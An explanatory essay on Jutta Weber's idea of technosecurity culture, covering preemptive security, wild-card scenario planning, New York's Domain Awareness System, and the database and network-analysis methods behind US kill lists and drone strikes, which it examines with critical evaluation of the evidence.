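# Jutta Weber on technosecurity culture: preemptive security, surveillance and algorithmic targeting

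## What does Jutta Weber mean by "technosecurity culture"?

Technosecurity culture is a concept from the social study of security, developed by Jutta Weber. It covers the practices, ideas, people and machines through which governments, armies and companies pursue security mainly by technical means, such as sensors, databases and algorithms. The same elements also make this approach seem normal. Weber applies the concept to both drone warfare and fingerprint checks at borders. She asks what kinds of danger the builders and users of such systems have learned to see, and who is harmed when they are wrong.

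Weber is professor of media, culture and society at Paderborn University in Germany. She studies the cultures of computing and, according to Re-Imagine Europe's short profile *Jutta Weber*, asks how and for whom their human and nonhuman actors work. Her publication list at Paderborn has 136 entries, including work on service robots, self-driving cars, kill lists and drone swarms.

Weber works in science and technology studies (STS), whose researchers study how science, technology and society shape one another. An STS researcher studying an airport scanner would ask who decided what counts as a suspicious object and what the manufacturer assumed about passengers' bodies. Many in the field use the word "technoscience" because they think research and engineering can no longer be separated. For example, a laboratory that writes a pattern-recognition program is doing research and building a tool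 at the same time, and its funders tend to care more about the application than about the understanding.

By preemption, Weber means acting against an imagined or predicted threat before there is evidence of a specific plan or act. Military lawyers usually reserve the word for a strike against an imminent attack, but Weber uses it more broadly, often together with prevention. In her 2021 chapter *Expanding technosecurity culture*, she cites the European security strategy presented in 2003 by Javier Solana, then the EU's foreign policy chief, who wanted Europe to be "ready to act before a crisis occurs". She also cites a 2016 criminal case in France, in which a 31-year-old man was sent to prison for two years. According to Weber, he had regularly visited jihadist websites, downloaded the plan of a major building in Paris and mocked the building on social media. Whether that amounts to a plan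 is debatable, and preemption leads to such disputes because authorities act before there is much evidence to weigh.

### Where the term comes from

Weber took the "technosecurity" part of her term from Armand Mattelart, a scholar of communication who wrote about the globalization of surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Mattelart used "techno-security" for a purely technological approach to gathering intelligence, "at the expense of human intelligence", meaning what agents and informants learn from other people. He was referring to the armed forces, and above all to the "revolution in military affairs", a phrase American defence planners used in the 1990s for their belief that computers, sensors and precision weapons were changing the nature of war.

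Network-centric warfare puts this belief into practice. Sensors in the air, in orbit and on the ground send readings over a digital network to computers, which combine them into a picture of the whole battlefield in near real time. Commanders use this picture to assign each target to the weapon best placed to hit it. Planners assumed that an army could engineer victory through better information, superior technology and tight links between intelligence, command and weapons. Weber describes the resulting logic as one of targeting, identifying and pursuing, and she also finds it in civilian policing.

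In *Tracking and Targeting*, the introduction to another journal issue on the same theme, Suchman, Follis and Weber (2017) trace these practices back well before the 1990s. Drawing on M. C. Elish's history of drone operations, they describe how US forces in Vietnam placed sensors along the paths of the Viet Cong and linked them to gunships and to bases where analysts read the signals. The signals were poor evidence of enemy movements, and the statistics the military produced to show success were no more reliable. Weber and her co-authors therefore do not need to start in 2001. They track what has changed and what has stayed the same, without arguing over whether today's systems are better or worse than the old ones.

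The other half of the term comes from a German source, Daase's *Sicherheitskultur* ("security culture"). It proposed culture as a common topic for researchers from several disciplines, including historians and legal scholars, who wanted to understand why security had become the leading category of politics. Weber adopts the idea for her own reasons: military logic has spread into civilian life, people perceive threats from more directions, and societies have become preoccupied with physical safety. STS had played only a marginal part in research on security and surveillance, which she saw as a gap.

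Weber turned to Donna Haraway, the feminist theorist of science who published the *Cyborg Manifesto* in 1985, for a theory of the machines themselves. Haraway described high-tech societies in which the lines between human and machine, or organism and artefact, were breaking down. One of her examples is the OncoMouse, a laboratory mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer. Weber also takes from Haraway the claim that a new way of knowing came with these hybrids, in which a non-linear technical rationality replaces the cause-and-effect reasoning of Newton's era. In security work, this would mean that a program only has to find that a person's data resemble the data of earlier attackers, and an analyst no longer has to explain why that person might plant a bomb.

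The boldest idea behind the concept is that correlation has taken the place of explanation across a whole era. Weber asserts this more than she shows it. Correlation can certainly replace explanation in a given system, but one would need studies of analysts at work to settle the much larger claim about an era.

### What "culture" adds

Mattelart uses "techno-security" to mean an approach that generals and intelligence chiefs adopt, and could presumably drop. Weber's "culture" is much broader and includes the police, secret services, think tanks, algorithms, social media, military doctrines and software engineers. STS scholars call anything that makes a difference to what happens next an actor (or "actant"), so Weber can include algorithms without crediting them with intentions.

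A case that Suchman and colleagues discuss illustrates this point. In July 2007 the crew of a US Apache helicopter fired on a group of more than a dozen people in a suburb of Baghdad. The whistleblower Chelsea Manning later leaked the gunsight video. Two of the people were Reuters journalists, whose cameras the crew took for weapons. Several things besides the crew's judgement influenced the decision to shoot. The crew had a narrow view through the gunsight and meant to protect an American infantry unit nearby. According to Ethan McCord, a soldier on the ground that day, the rules of engagement let troops engage anyone who they felt threatened them. And when a blue van stopped to pick up a wounded man, the crew reported it as a black truck of a type that soldiers associated with insurgents.

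The crew was not mistaken about everything it saw. The outline of a rifle is visible in the video, and McCord also points to the silhouette of what looked like a rocket launcher. No algorithm picked out a target, so the case is good evidence for the long list of actors but not for any claim about automation.

Weber wants researchers to study technology as discourse, practice and artefact together. To study the discourse, she looks at how the German research ministry explained its security programme. The ministry favoured scenario-based research because it would lead to practical security products that match users' needs. Weber objects that the technical fix is built into the programme before anybody has considered whether poverty or inequality lies behind the threat. The ministry also wanted its products to be compatible with a free society, a condition that she quotes but does not discuss.

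The artefacts matter because designers build instructions for action into them, which STS scholars call "scripts". Scripts include categories, which a system uses to sort people once it is running. Weber's clearest example is face recognition. She cites a 2004 study by Geof Givens and co-authors to argue that such software may be biased by sex, race or age if it recognises some age groups or skin colours more easily than others. This bias can arise without anyone intending it. A program reports a match when the similarity between a face and a stored image passes a threshold, so if it performs unevenly across groups, one threshold will treat them unequally. People it recognises easily are easier to find on a watch list, and people it recognises badly are more likely to be mistaken for someone else. The 2004 study does not measure the error rates of systems on sale today, but the same bias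 can arise in any system that applies one threshold and performs unevenly across groups.

Her other examples are less visual. Torin Monahan described how electronic welfare payment systems in the United States discriminate, especially against women. Geoffrey Bowker and colleagues looked at how police use social network analysis, which maps who is in contact with whom. The method handles huge amounts of data, but it gives more weight to the form of a contact than to its content. For example, it can register that two people spoke forty times in a month but miss that they are sisters looking after the same sick parent.

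Technosecurity culture is a broad concept that covers doctrine, software, funding language and fear, but it does not rank them. The concept alone is therefore not enough to decide which of them to change first, or whom to hold responsible for a wrongful arrest. Weber offers it as a perspective, and it deserves credit as one. Her chapter does not include the comparisons a causal explanation would need, for instance between two police forces with the same software but different habits.

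### Modern security and technosecurity

In March 2020 the journal *Science as Culture* published a special issue on the concept, Weber and Kämpf (2020), *Technosecurity Cultures*. Its introduction begins with a speech from Donald Trump's election campaign on national security, immigration and terrorism, in which he called for "a new screening test for the threats we face today". One library record lists the introduction as Kämpf and Weber (2020), *Technosecurity Cultures*, while Paderborn's own record lists it as Weber (2020), *Introduction*.

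The opening is apt because screening tests come from medicine, where doctors give them to people who have no symptoms. Using the phrase for immigration implies that everyone who arrives is a possible case, and that some procedure can tell the dangerous from the harmless before they have done anything. It also makes the political question of whom a country should admit sound technical.

Suchman and colleagues describe conventional security as identifying a danger from evidence and reasoning about its causes. They argue that the United States and its European allies have increasingly turned threat identification into a predictive technoscience that deals with risks. Because risks have no natural limit, demands for preemptive measures keep growing.

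Weber and Michael Nagenborg drew the contrast between modern security and technosecurity more sharply in another 2020 text, which Paderborn University lists under the title *TechnoSecuritySociety*. They see the crucial difference in how each relates to the future. Practitioners of technosecurity try to "premediate" any possible event, which means playing it through in advance, in stories, simulations or data, so that it cannot surprise them. They include even events they consider highly unlikely, which futures researchers call wild cards, because they fear that one might turn into a catastrophe. Weber and Nagenborg conclude that nobody can understand technosecurity by studying one device at a time.

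Someone averting a specific danger looks for a specific actor and a way to stop them, and can finish the job, but someone managing risk in Weber's sense never finishes, because there is always another eventuality to imagine. The difference also matters for the person under suspicion, because it is much harder to answer a suspicion based on resemblance than an accusation about a plan.

The contrast oversimplifies the history. States took precautions against vague dangers long before they had databases, and detectives still build cases on evidence. The contrast is more useful for describing two approaches to security that can operate side by side, sometimes in the same police station.

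### Critique or collaboration

Austin, Bellanova and Kaufmann (2019) write in *Doing and mediating critique* that the question of what it means to study security critically still troubles the field. Weber's answer is critique from outside the security institutions. With Suchman and Follis, she concludes that the evidence strengthens the case against growing investment in tracking and targeting technologies. They argue for building less of this technology and don't advise security agencies on how to improve it.

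Evans, Leese and Rychnovská (2020), in *Science, technology, security*, share much of Weber's diagnosis but recommend a different response, which they call critical collaboration. They do not argue against Weber by name. They want researchers to work cautiously with security practitioners and to take some responsibility for what those practitioners do. They acknowledge that governments can use a critical scholar as cover, and that a researcher who spends years among border guards may start to talk like them. Mark Neocleous, whom they cite, opposes all such collaborations.

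Their evidence is three episodes from their own work. The most telling is Matthias Leese's research on predictive policing in Germany and Switzerland, where police forces were trying out software that estimates where crime is likely. Leese and a colleague expected to find profiling and discrimination, and planned to keep their distance. They did find some worrying tendencies, but they also found officers who were struggling with the software's legal and ethical side and wanted to understand the theories and models behind it. A formal presentation at one police department turned into a three-hour conversation, mostly about what algorithmic analysis might do to society. This fits poorly with the idea that correlation has displaced causal reasoning, at least among these officers.

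Sam Weiss Evans worked more as an insider. He joined the committees of iGEM, an international competition in which students engineer organisms. After a team from Minnesota tried in 2016 to build a gene drive (a genetic change designed to spread through a whole wild population), he helped draft the competition's policy on the technique. Evans and colleagues call it the first such policy in the world. He also admits that he sometimes wondered whether he was reinforcing the assumptions he had come to question.

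Dagmar Rychnovská stayed outside, and her case shows the drawbacks of doing so. She and her co-authors criticised the Czech habit of treating disinformation as a war with Russia. A major newspaper rejected their commentary, and after a smaller magazine published it, some commentators called writing it the act of "useful idiots". Some of the ideas later entered the wider debate.

Collaboration gave Leese access and a hearing before the police had settled on a system. A critic who stayed away would have missed the officers' doubts. But a researcher who helps make predictive policing responsible has more or less accepted that it will be used, while Weber's position leaves room to reject it. It is also hard to tell how much the collaborators achieved, or whether they failed, because Evans and colleagues count shared reflection as success and decline to set criteria such as changed policy or behaviour.

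The two camps are closer in practice than in theory. Weber leads two research networks with funding from the same German ministry whose security programme she criticised, and one of them is on human control of autonomous weapons. The collaborations that went well took place in unusually open settings, with police forces running trials and in a student competition. None of the three episodes took place inside a secret military targeting programme, where an outside researcher would be unlikely to be given access.

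## Why does preventive security keep spreading into everyday life?

Weber's fullest answer begins with a short story. A swarm of artificial insects, called "synsects", attacks eleven-year-old Julie while she inspects the rabbit hutches on her family's organic farm, and she runs indoors with red marks on her face and arms. The story comes from FESTOS, a security research project that ran until the end of 2011. The European Commission funded it to work out how criminals and terrorists might misuse new technologies.

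The FESTOS team described about 80 technologies and asked experts to rate more than 30 of them. According to FESTOS's *Final Report Summary*, 288 experts scored each technology from 1 to 5 for how easily someone could misuse it, and again for how severe the threat would be. The team multiplied the two scores. Phone applications that combine several sources of data ranked first with 12.9 out of 25, and cyborg insects ranked seventh with 10.3.

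For its stories, however, the team wanted wild cards, meaning very unlikely catastrophes. Karl-Heinz Steinmüller, a futures researcher who also writes science fiction, drafted four scenarios based on ideas from an expert workshop. In the insect scenario, air travel stops, food prices soar, and riots break out in Latin America and North Africa. Radical environmentalists, terrorists or profiteers might be responsible, or the cause might be a manufacturing error.

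Weber calls such dangers "possibilistic", a term she takes from the sociologist Lee Clarke. A planner who thinks in possibilities takes a disaster seriously because it could happen at all, rather than weighing it by its probability.

### Herman Kahn's method without his enemy

Scenario writing of this kind comes from Cold War nuclear planning. Nobody had experienced a war between nuclear powers or could stage one as an experiment, so strategists played out possible wars on paper, as board games and later in computer simulations. Herman Kahn of the RAND think tank did this in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), where he considered hundreds of millions of deaths and planned for life afterwards. He answered his critics in 1962 with *Thinking about the Unthinkable*. According to Weber, Kahn ignored how probable each scenario was, but she credits him with turning nuclear deterrence into a set of options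 that people could argue about.

Kahn had to think about only one kind of war, against one known opponent, the Soviet bloc. Planners after September 11 face an open-ended list of threats, which in Solana's 2003 strategy included terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, organised crime and migration from failed states. Weber reads wild cards as a sign that planners no longer know which threats matter and so invent more as a precaution.

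The contrast fits FESTOS, whose insect scenario has neither a known enemy nor a working weapon, better than it fits counterterrorism. In 2001 American officials knew al Qaeda, which had already bombed two American embassies and a warship, but they lacked a good idea of its next method.

### How the process feeds itself

Weber describes a security spiral that begins when imagined risks multiply. A team that searches for threats will find some, and each one gives the team another place to look. In FESTOS, for example, researchers called their 33 threats the tip of the iceberg and recommended a wider search. They also found that even experts had little awareness of such threats and took this as confirmation that the project was important, though the experts may simply have seen less danger.

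Suspicion then begins to outweigh evidence. In *Wild Cards. Imagination als Katastrophenprävention*, the German article behind her chapter, Weber (2014) describes the case of the sociologist Andrej Holm. Germany's federal police noticed him through an internet search because he used words, such as "gentrification", that a militant group had also used. They watched him for a year, arrested him, and released him three weeks later amid international protests. The police also alleged that he had met secretively with suspected members of the group. They treated even missing data as suspicious, counting it against him that he had gone to some meetings without his mobile phone.

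Weber argues that authorities then turn to a technical fix. FESTOS is a poor example of this, because its team imagined high-tech disasters but evidently did not conclude that the public needed more surveillance. The experts the team consulted on prevention preferred codes of conduct and internal rules at research institutes, and most of them doubted that any control would improve public security much. The team recommended university courses on the dangers of new technologies. It also proposed research into technical countermeasures, but its main advice was about how scientists should govern themselves.

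Authorities that choose databases have a reason to keep filling them, because people value larger databases more. Weber cites US-VISIT, a programme under which American officers photograph and fingerprint foreigners at the border. Some 30,000 employees of various agencies had access to these records. Analysts can search such collections for patterns and recombine known scenarios in the hope of anticipating the next attack. In doing so they identify further risks, and the process starts again.

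Prevention can also create physical dangers. Citing the sociologist Stefan Kaufmann, Weber writes that increased funding for security research led to rapid growth in the number of laboratories working with dangerous pathogens. A pathogen might escape by accident, or somebody might steal it. This is the most convincing part of the spiral, because every additional laboratory is another place where an accident can happen, whether or not the public is afraid. But Weber does not count the laboratories or the accidents, and a full assessment would also have to include any vaccines or diagnostic tests the work produced.

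### New York and London

Weber's main example of military methods in civilian life is New York's Domain Awareness System, which the police developed with Microsoft. As in network-centric warfare, the system combines data from many sensors into one shared picture in real time. According to Weber, the sensors include 3,000 cameras, 1,600 radiation detectors and more than a hundred number-plate readers. Police can follow a person or a car across the city, or reconstruct their movements over the previous weeks.

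These figures describe the system around the time of its launch. DNAinfo's *NYPD and Microsoft Join Forces to Fight New York Crime* (2012) reports that the system had about 3,000 cameras when the mayor presented it on August 8, 2012. AFP's *New York police launch high-tech surveillance* (2012) places most of them in Manhattan's financial and business districts. The number of detectors is less certain. The journalist Alexander Reed Kelly, in *Big Brother Gets Established in NYC*, quoted launch coverage that put it at 2,600. Weber used the same figures in 2014 and 2021.

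*‘Assume there’s a camera now’* (Brand, 2026) cites former mayor Eric Adams's figure of more than 80,000 cameras now feeding the system, over 25 times the number at launch. The city wants to connect another 20,000 cameras in public housing, and tenant associations at two complexes have sued to stop it. In February 2026 the privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026) condemned "Domain Awareness System 2.0", police commissioner Jessica Tisch's plan to give officers in the field real-time alerts from number-plate readers, drone footage and other tools.

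The purpose has widened as well. The NYPD's policy *Domain Awareness System* (2026) describes a counterterrorism platform that now brings together much of the information officers use in ordinary police work. Officers can look up emergency calls, arrest reports, and a person's possible addresses, vehicles and associates without a court's permission. According to the policy, the system cannot perform facial recognition, but officers may run still images from it through a separate tool that can. The department removed the draft policy's statement that the system used no artificial intelligence or machine learning, explaining that public comments had pointed to a lack of standard definitions.

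The system includes a police camera pointed at the bedroom window of Pamela Wridt and Robert Sauve, a couple in Brooklyn. According to The Intercept's *An NYPD Camera Points Directly Into Their Bedroom* (2025), they have put mirror tint on all their windows and no longer open them on hot days. Some of their neighbours avoid the street, while others regard the camera as their own security system. In October 2025 the couple sued the city, arguing that the police can combine records to uncover political, religious and private ties that no single source would reveal. Their lawyers know of at least one case in which data from the system reached the federal immigration authorities, although NYPD policy rules out sharing for immigration enforcement. By July 2026, when the Constitutional Accountability Center (2026) filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, the suit had become a proposed class action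 and the city had asked the court to dismiss it.

Preventive security has spread in New York, but only partly for the reasons Weber gives. Joseph Pascarella, a former police captain, told Brand that he had expected the public to reject the first camera network in 2008. He concluded that once officials mention terrorism, "the public kind of gives the government a pass". Yet when Adams asked businesses in 2024 to share their camera feeds, he talked about catching criminals after a rise in offences, and owners have since registered more than 5,500 cameras. Fear of another September 11 helps to explain why the city built the network, but ordinary crimes such as street robbery, which are not wild cards, explain more of its later growth. Pascarella believes the cameras have helped to reduce crime, which civil liberties groups question. Weak oversight probably played a part too. Aronczyk (2026)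 reports in *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* that the police paid for and adopted their systems without the public scrutiny cities usually require.

Weber expects the objection that New York is a special case, still marked by September 11, and that European data protection law would prevent anything similar. She answers with the 2012 London Olympics, where more than 13,000 British soldiers were on duty or on standby, along with aircraft carriers, ground-to-air missiles and drones. She adds that the authorities temporarily suspended data protection and basic rights. As an example, she says police briefly detained peaceful demonstrators and then barred them from the Olympic zone until the Games ended. That was a serious restriction on those demonstrators, but it does not show that the law itself was suspended.

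London is the clearer case of militarisation because the armed forces took part, though only for one event. New York's system is permanent, but its link to the military is a resemblance in design, which police could have arrived at on their own. *Civil and military techno-security*, Weber's 2014 conference abstract, more cautiously proposed to discuss "possible parallels" between the two fields.

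### When an unlikely disaster deserves preparation

Before September 2001, American air-defence planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner would crash into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as too unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea. The 9/11 Commission recounts this episode in *Foresight — and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report, and looks for ways to "institutionalize imagination". It points to a method that intelligence agencies had developed since Pearl Harbor. Analysts think about how a surprise attack might happen, identify signs of the most dangerous possibilities, and collect intelligence on those signs where they can. The government then adopts defences against the worst possibilities, or at least arranges for earlier warning.

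This method starts with imagination, but the search for telltale signs can then correct it with evidence. The method also addresses a weakness of relying on past experience. The 9/11 Commission noted that al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks. Anyone who projected that number forward would have badly underestimated the danger.

Expected loss is the harm of an event multiplied by its probability, so even a very rare disaster can deserve preparation. In 2011 Newsday reported on plans for responding to a nuclear explosion in Manhattan. Officials believed planning could save hundreds of thousands of lives, mainly by teaching people to shelter from the fallout. Ray Kelly, then New York's police commissioner, told the city council in words close to Kahn's title, "We are paid to think about the unthinkable."

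Suppose, for illustration, that such advice would save 100,000 lives in an explosion, that the government values each life at $10 million, and that the campaign costs $10 million a year. The lives would be worth $1 trillion, so the campaign would pay for itself if the chance of an explosion were at least 1 in 100,000 a year.

Weber objects that nobody has a usable probability to put into such a calculation. If the true chance were 1 in 10 million, the same campaign would cost a hundred times more than it was worth, and there is no record of nuclear terrorism to help choose between the two figures. FESTOS asked its experts how likely each threat was, but they were guessing about technologies that mostly did not exist yet. Its ranking by potential for abuse left out the chance that anyone would try.

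The missing probabilities are a bigger problem for expensive measures than for cheap ones. On the same assumptions, a surveillance network that cost $1 billion a year would be justified only if the event it guarded against had a yearly chance of at least 1 in 1,000, even if it saved just as many people. A mistaken surveillance network would also invade people's privacy, whereas a mistaken shelter campaign would waste only money. The calculation therefore supports some preparation for wild cards, but not most of what Weber criticises.

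Weber also objects that scenarios draw attention away from the causes of terrorism, organised crime and mass migration, such as poverty and colonialism. She makes the same objection to Germany's security research programme. But by her own account, Solana listed growing poverty among the world's problems in his strategy and wrote that purely military means could not deal with any of the new threats. A government can mention poverty in a strategy and still spend the money on sensors, but Weber would have to compare budgets to show that this happened, and she does not.

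Weber's claim about fear has the same gap. Her evidence is strategy papers, research programmes and individual cases. These can show how officials justify preventive measures, but not how much scenarios raise public fear or security spending. Measuring this would require opinion polls from before and after a well-publicised scenario, or the budgets of similar agencies that did and did not use scenarios. At the end of the German article, Weber writes that people who invent stories about insect swarms in publicly funded projects are "possibly" fuelling a high-tech build-up in civil security. The 2021 chapter leaves out this cautious remark. Elsewhere in both versions, she states without this caution that wild cards heighten people's sense of threat and drive the spiral onward.

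## How does a database produce people to target?

The pressure to keep filling databases has its gravest consequences when a government uses them to choose whom to kill. In *Keep Adding. Kill Lists, Drone Warfare and the Politics of Databases* (2016), which covers the American practice of killing terrorism suspects abroad, Weber argues that databases and search algorithms help create new targets, as well as storing the names of people officials have already chosen. She restated the argument in a German article, *»Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt«* ("A carefully constructed machine of violence", 2024).

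### The disposition matrix

Weber's main example is the disposition matrix, which the Obama administration built to merge the CIA's and the military's separate lists of people to capture or kill. A suspect's "disposition" is what the government plans to do with that person. According to a press report quoted by the website Privacy SOS, the matrix listed suspects' names alongside the resources for tracking them down, including sealed indictments and clandestine operations. It also included plans for suspects beyond the reach of American drones. The government expected to keep adding names to its kill or capture lists for years.

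Weber quotes the geographers Ian Shaw and Majed Akhter, who argue that the merger centralised the management of life and death in the White House. She writes that Donald Trump later abolished the matrix and returned authority over targeted killings to the military, and that Joe Biden reintroduced the matrix in modified form. Her account ends in 2024, before Trump's second term.

The press report describes the matrix as a tool for planning how to reach suspects whose names officials already had. Weber describes it as a flexible database that analysts can also search with data-mining algorithms, which would let them find new suspects. Her argument depends on this second use, for which there is much less public evidence.

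### From one suspect to thousands

The process Weber describes starts with collecting data, most of it signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic traces. She lists video feeds, mobile phones, location data, emails and social media posts.

A traditional relational database keeps records in tables with fixed columns, so its designers must decide in advance what to record about everybody. Newer "NoSQL" databases can hold a phone number, a video clip and an informant's note together without fitting them into the same columns, so an agency can store material before anyone knows how it will be used.

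Social network analysis, the contact-mapping method that police also use, connects the people in the collection. Sociologists developed it on paper in the early twentieth century. It became important to the US military after September 11, when critics accused American officials of failing to "connect the dots". A 2006 Army and Marine Corps manual on fighting insurgencies recommended it, and supporters credited it with helping to find Saddam Hussein.

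There is independent evidence that soldiers learned to pick targets this way. KUNC's *U.S. Connects the Dots to Catch Roadside Bombers* (2010) describes a one-week course at Fort Bragg called "Advanced Network Analysis and Targeting". The teacher, McCulloh, had a doctorate in network science and was on leave from his post in Baghdad. His students would soon work against roadside bombs in Iraq, mainly by selecting targets for military operations.

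According to Weber, analysts often use a simple quantitative rule that treats people as more suspicious the more often they are in contact with a suspect. The rule applies to relatives and friends as much as to accomplices. She adds that searches in the disposition matrix often covered two or three steps, from a suspect to his contacts, then to their contacts, and sometimes to those people's contacts.

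If everyone in a phone database has 50 contacts, a search two steps out from one suspect reaches up to 2,500 people, and a search three steps out reaches up to 125,000. The real totals would be lower, because friends tend to know the same people. Not everyone within three steps becomes a target, since analysts use these searches to find people worth a closer look, but a man can come under scrutiny because of a call between two people he has never met.

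Each new record also adds possible links to all the existing ones. A collection of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, and a collection of 2,000 contains 1,999,000, so doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Some of those pairs will share a mosque, a phone shop or a travel date by coincidence. This is why Weber says correlation becomes more "productive" as the collection grows. She thinks it also helps explain why the government merged its lists, although officials had an administrative reason too, because two agencies with separate lists can end up hunting the same man.

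Fear of missing an attacker also leads analysts to set broad search criteria, which bring in more innocent people. Weber cites the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who argued in 2006 that data mining works better the more precisely analysts can define what they are looking for. But terrorism has no agreed international definition, and American agencies use several.

Loosening an algorithm's criteria even slightly can flag many more innocent people. Suppose 100 people in a country of 10 million are planning attacks, and an algorithm identifies 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. If analysts loosen the criteria until it identifies 99 of the 100, and the false alarms rise to 5 per cent, it flags nine more attackers and about 400,000 more innocent people. Investigators would then need other evidence to clear nearly everyone flagged.

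Weber gives less attention to how more data can help the innocent. For example, a record showing that a suspect's frequent caller is the suspect's doctor could clear the doctor. Her argument is much stronger about adding more people to a database than about adding facts about people already in it.

### Trial and error without an explanation

Weber calls the way analysts search these collections "systematized tinkering". A program tries many combinations, keeps the ones that look useful and builds on them in the next round. It might find that several known militants changed phones in the same week and then visited the same town. It would then look for other people who did both. Analysts assume that past correlations will recur.

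Weber's broader claim is that correlation has replaced causal explanation, and in her 2016 conference abstract *'Find, Fix, Finish'* she applies it to drone warfare. In the 2024 article she also uses the term "abduction", which in logic means proposing a hypothesis that would explain an observation. Doctors and detectives reason this way, and she grants in a footnote that abduction can be constructive. But doctors usually test a hypothesis before they operate. Weber worries about automated guesses that lead to a killing.

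A method can be reliable without a causal theory. A bank can spot stolen credit cards from unusual spending without understanding thieves, because its customers soon report whether its alerts were correct. Counterterrorism analysts have few confirmed attackers to learn from, and after a drone strike they may never find out whether the person killed was planning anything. This lack of feedback seems a more serious problem than the lack of a causal theory.

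Weber comes close to this point when she writes that error is built into these systems as part of their "optimization". She draws on Marijn Hoijtink, a scholar of military technology, who argues that an experimental style of warfare is largely immune to failure because armed forces can treat every result as useful data and point to what the next experiment may achieve.

Causes still matter for the decision to kill, however good the correlations are. A preemptive killing prevents an attack only if the victim would otherwise have carried one out or helped with it. An attacker's brother may use the same phones, sleep in the same house and drive the same car, yet have no part in the plan.

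### Vietnam as a computer laboratory

Weber traces this way of targeting to the Vietnam War. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, American patrols collected information about people in the countryside, and IBM mainframes sorted and classified it. The military wanted statistics and models that would predict insurgent activity. Citing the anthropologist Roberto González, Weber writes that the military also used the system to produce kill lists.

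Igloo White was the sensor network that produced the unreliable readings Suchman, Follis and Weber described. An aircraft relayed the signals to a surveillance centre in Thailand, which used them to plan operations and supply targets for air strikes. Weber quotes Erik Reichborn-Kjennerud, who writes that the system turned the enemy into an anonymous technical signature, much like a submarine's.

According to the India's World review *The World According to Military Targeting*, his 2025 book begins even earlier, with the aerial mapping of industrial networks in the Second World War, which gave planners the illusion that they could take a society apart node by node. He also argues that targeting "generates enemies" as well as destroying them, which is close to Weber's view.

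Weber sees an unbroken line from Igloo White to present-day targeting software. The programmes share a similar ambition but did different jobs. Igloo White detected movement along a route, and the people it helped to kill were where the sensors had registered something. Network analysis can lead to a person who is nowhere near a battlefield because of whom he knows. Weber does name one change since Igloo White. She writes that the basic AI techniques are old, but the amount of data and computing power is new.

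### From names to patterns of life

The CIA began its programme of targeted killing in Yemen in November 2002 and extended it to Pakistan in June 2004. Suchman and colleagues describe how the agency moved from killing named individuals to striking people based on "signatures" or "patterns of life", such as their locations, associations and everyday movements. Drone operators can carry out such a strike without knowing whom they are killing.

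Suchman and colleagues cite figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which had counted at least 3,734 confirmed US drone strikes as of August 2017. The Bureau estimated that the strikes had killed between 6,562 and 9,561 people, including 753 to 1,427 civilians. That is about one civilian in every nine deaths on the low estimates and one in seven on the high ones. These totals do not separate strikes on named people from strikes on people who matched a pattern, so they cannot show whether the change in method put civilians at greater risk.

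In 2009, CIA director Leon Panetta called the drone "very precise" and "very limited in terms of collateral damage", as Krasmann and Weber (2015) note in their *Editorial* to a journal issue on drones. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025), Lucy Suchman distinguishes a weapon's precision from how people become targets. For example, a missile can land within a metre of the right phone while the wrong man is carrying it. Network analysis adds to the impression of accuracy. *Targeting from a Distance* (Mayer and Weber, 2021) places it at the core of a military "rhetoric of precision" that promises "high value" targets.

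The phone matters because much of the data is metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. *Programming Insight*, a Berkeley dissertation about the data company Palantir, quotes former NSA director Michael Hayden on organisations that "kill people based on metadata". His remark is strong evidence that metadata contributes to lethal decisions, but it doesn't show how much other intelligence an agency requires before a strike.

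Weber also points to Skynet, an NSA programme known from leaked documents. She cites a 2016 article in which Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup criticised its algorithms as scientifically unsound. According to the headline, the programme "may" be killing thousands of innocent people. If Grothoff and Porup were right about the algorithms, nobody should have relied on the results, but that does not establish which strikes, if any, were based on them.

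E-International Relations' *Death by Data* states that for many communities in Pakistan and Yemen, computers are already making life-and-death decisions. Weber's 2016 abstract is more careful, saying that human and nonhuman decisions are closely intertwined and that this makes a messy process even harder to trace.

### The watchlist and the limits of secrecy

Officials used the Terrorist Screening Database, an FBI watchlist, when compiling the disposition matrix. Weber cites a December 2023 CBS News report that the list had nearly doubled in six years, to about two million people. Tens of thousands of people had complained to the government about being on it, and 98 per cent of them were "false positives".

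The figure covers only people who complained, so it does not mean that 98 per cent of the people on the list are innocent. By Weber's own explanation, the authorities had flagged those who complained because their names resembled those of other people in the database. The figure is therefore evidence of confusion over names. It does not measure how often data mining picks out the wrong person, which is what Weber wants to use it for.

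Anwar and Klonowska (2025) point out in *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects* that governments use lists for purposes ranging from border controls to choosing targets in armed conflict. A traveller who shares a name with someone on a watchlist may miss a flight, but the same confusion in a targeting list could get him killed. The growth of the watchlist also fits Weber's account, although a list can double simply because agencies rarely delete anyone.

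Secrecy prevents a better test of Weber's account. Krasmann and Weber complained in 2015 that the government disclosed neither its criteria for targets nor the number of victims. Weber has to infer how the disposition matrix works from what data mining generally does, and she cites general books on profiling and big data. She may well be right, but an outsider cannot tell how many of the names in the matrix came from an algorithm, an informant or an official who had been following the same man for years.

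### A targeting office in Anbar

*Target Practice* (Lindsay 2017) is one of the few detailed accounts from inside such an operation. It describes the six months Lindsay served as a naval reservist at the headquarters of an American special operations task force in western Iraq in 2007 and 2008. The unit had about 400 people and was built around Navy SEALs. It carried out more than 200 raids and captured more than 300 people.

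Its doctrine was "find, fix, finish, exploit and analyse". Intelligence staff would identify and locate a suspect, and a raiding party would capture or kill him. Interrogations and seized documents would then provide leads for the next raid. In theory, this process turns each target into more targets, much as Weber describes.

In practice the unit had no central database. Its file server held more than a million files and gained an average of 526 a day, half of them duplicates. Departing teams left material in folders with names like "Rob's stuff", and their successors rebuilt much of it from scratch. Database searches could fail because the same Arabic name could be spelled several ways in English. Lindsay uses the historian Paul Edwards's term "data friction" for the time, energy and attention people spend collecting, moving and checking data.

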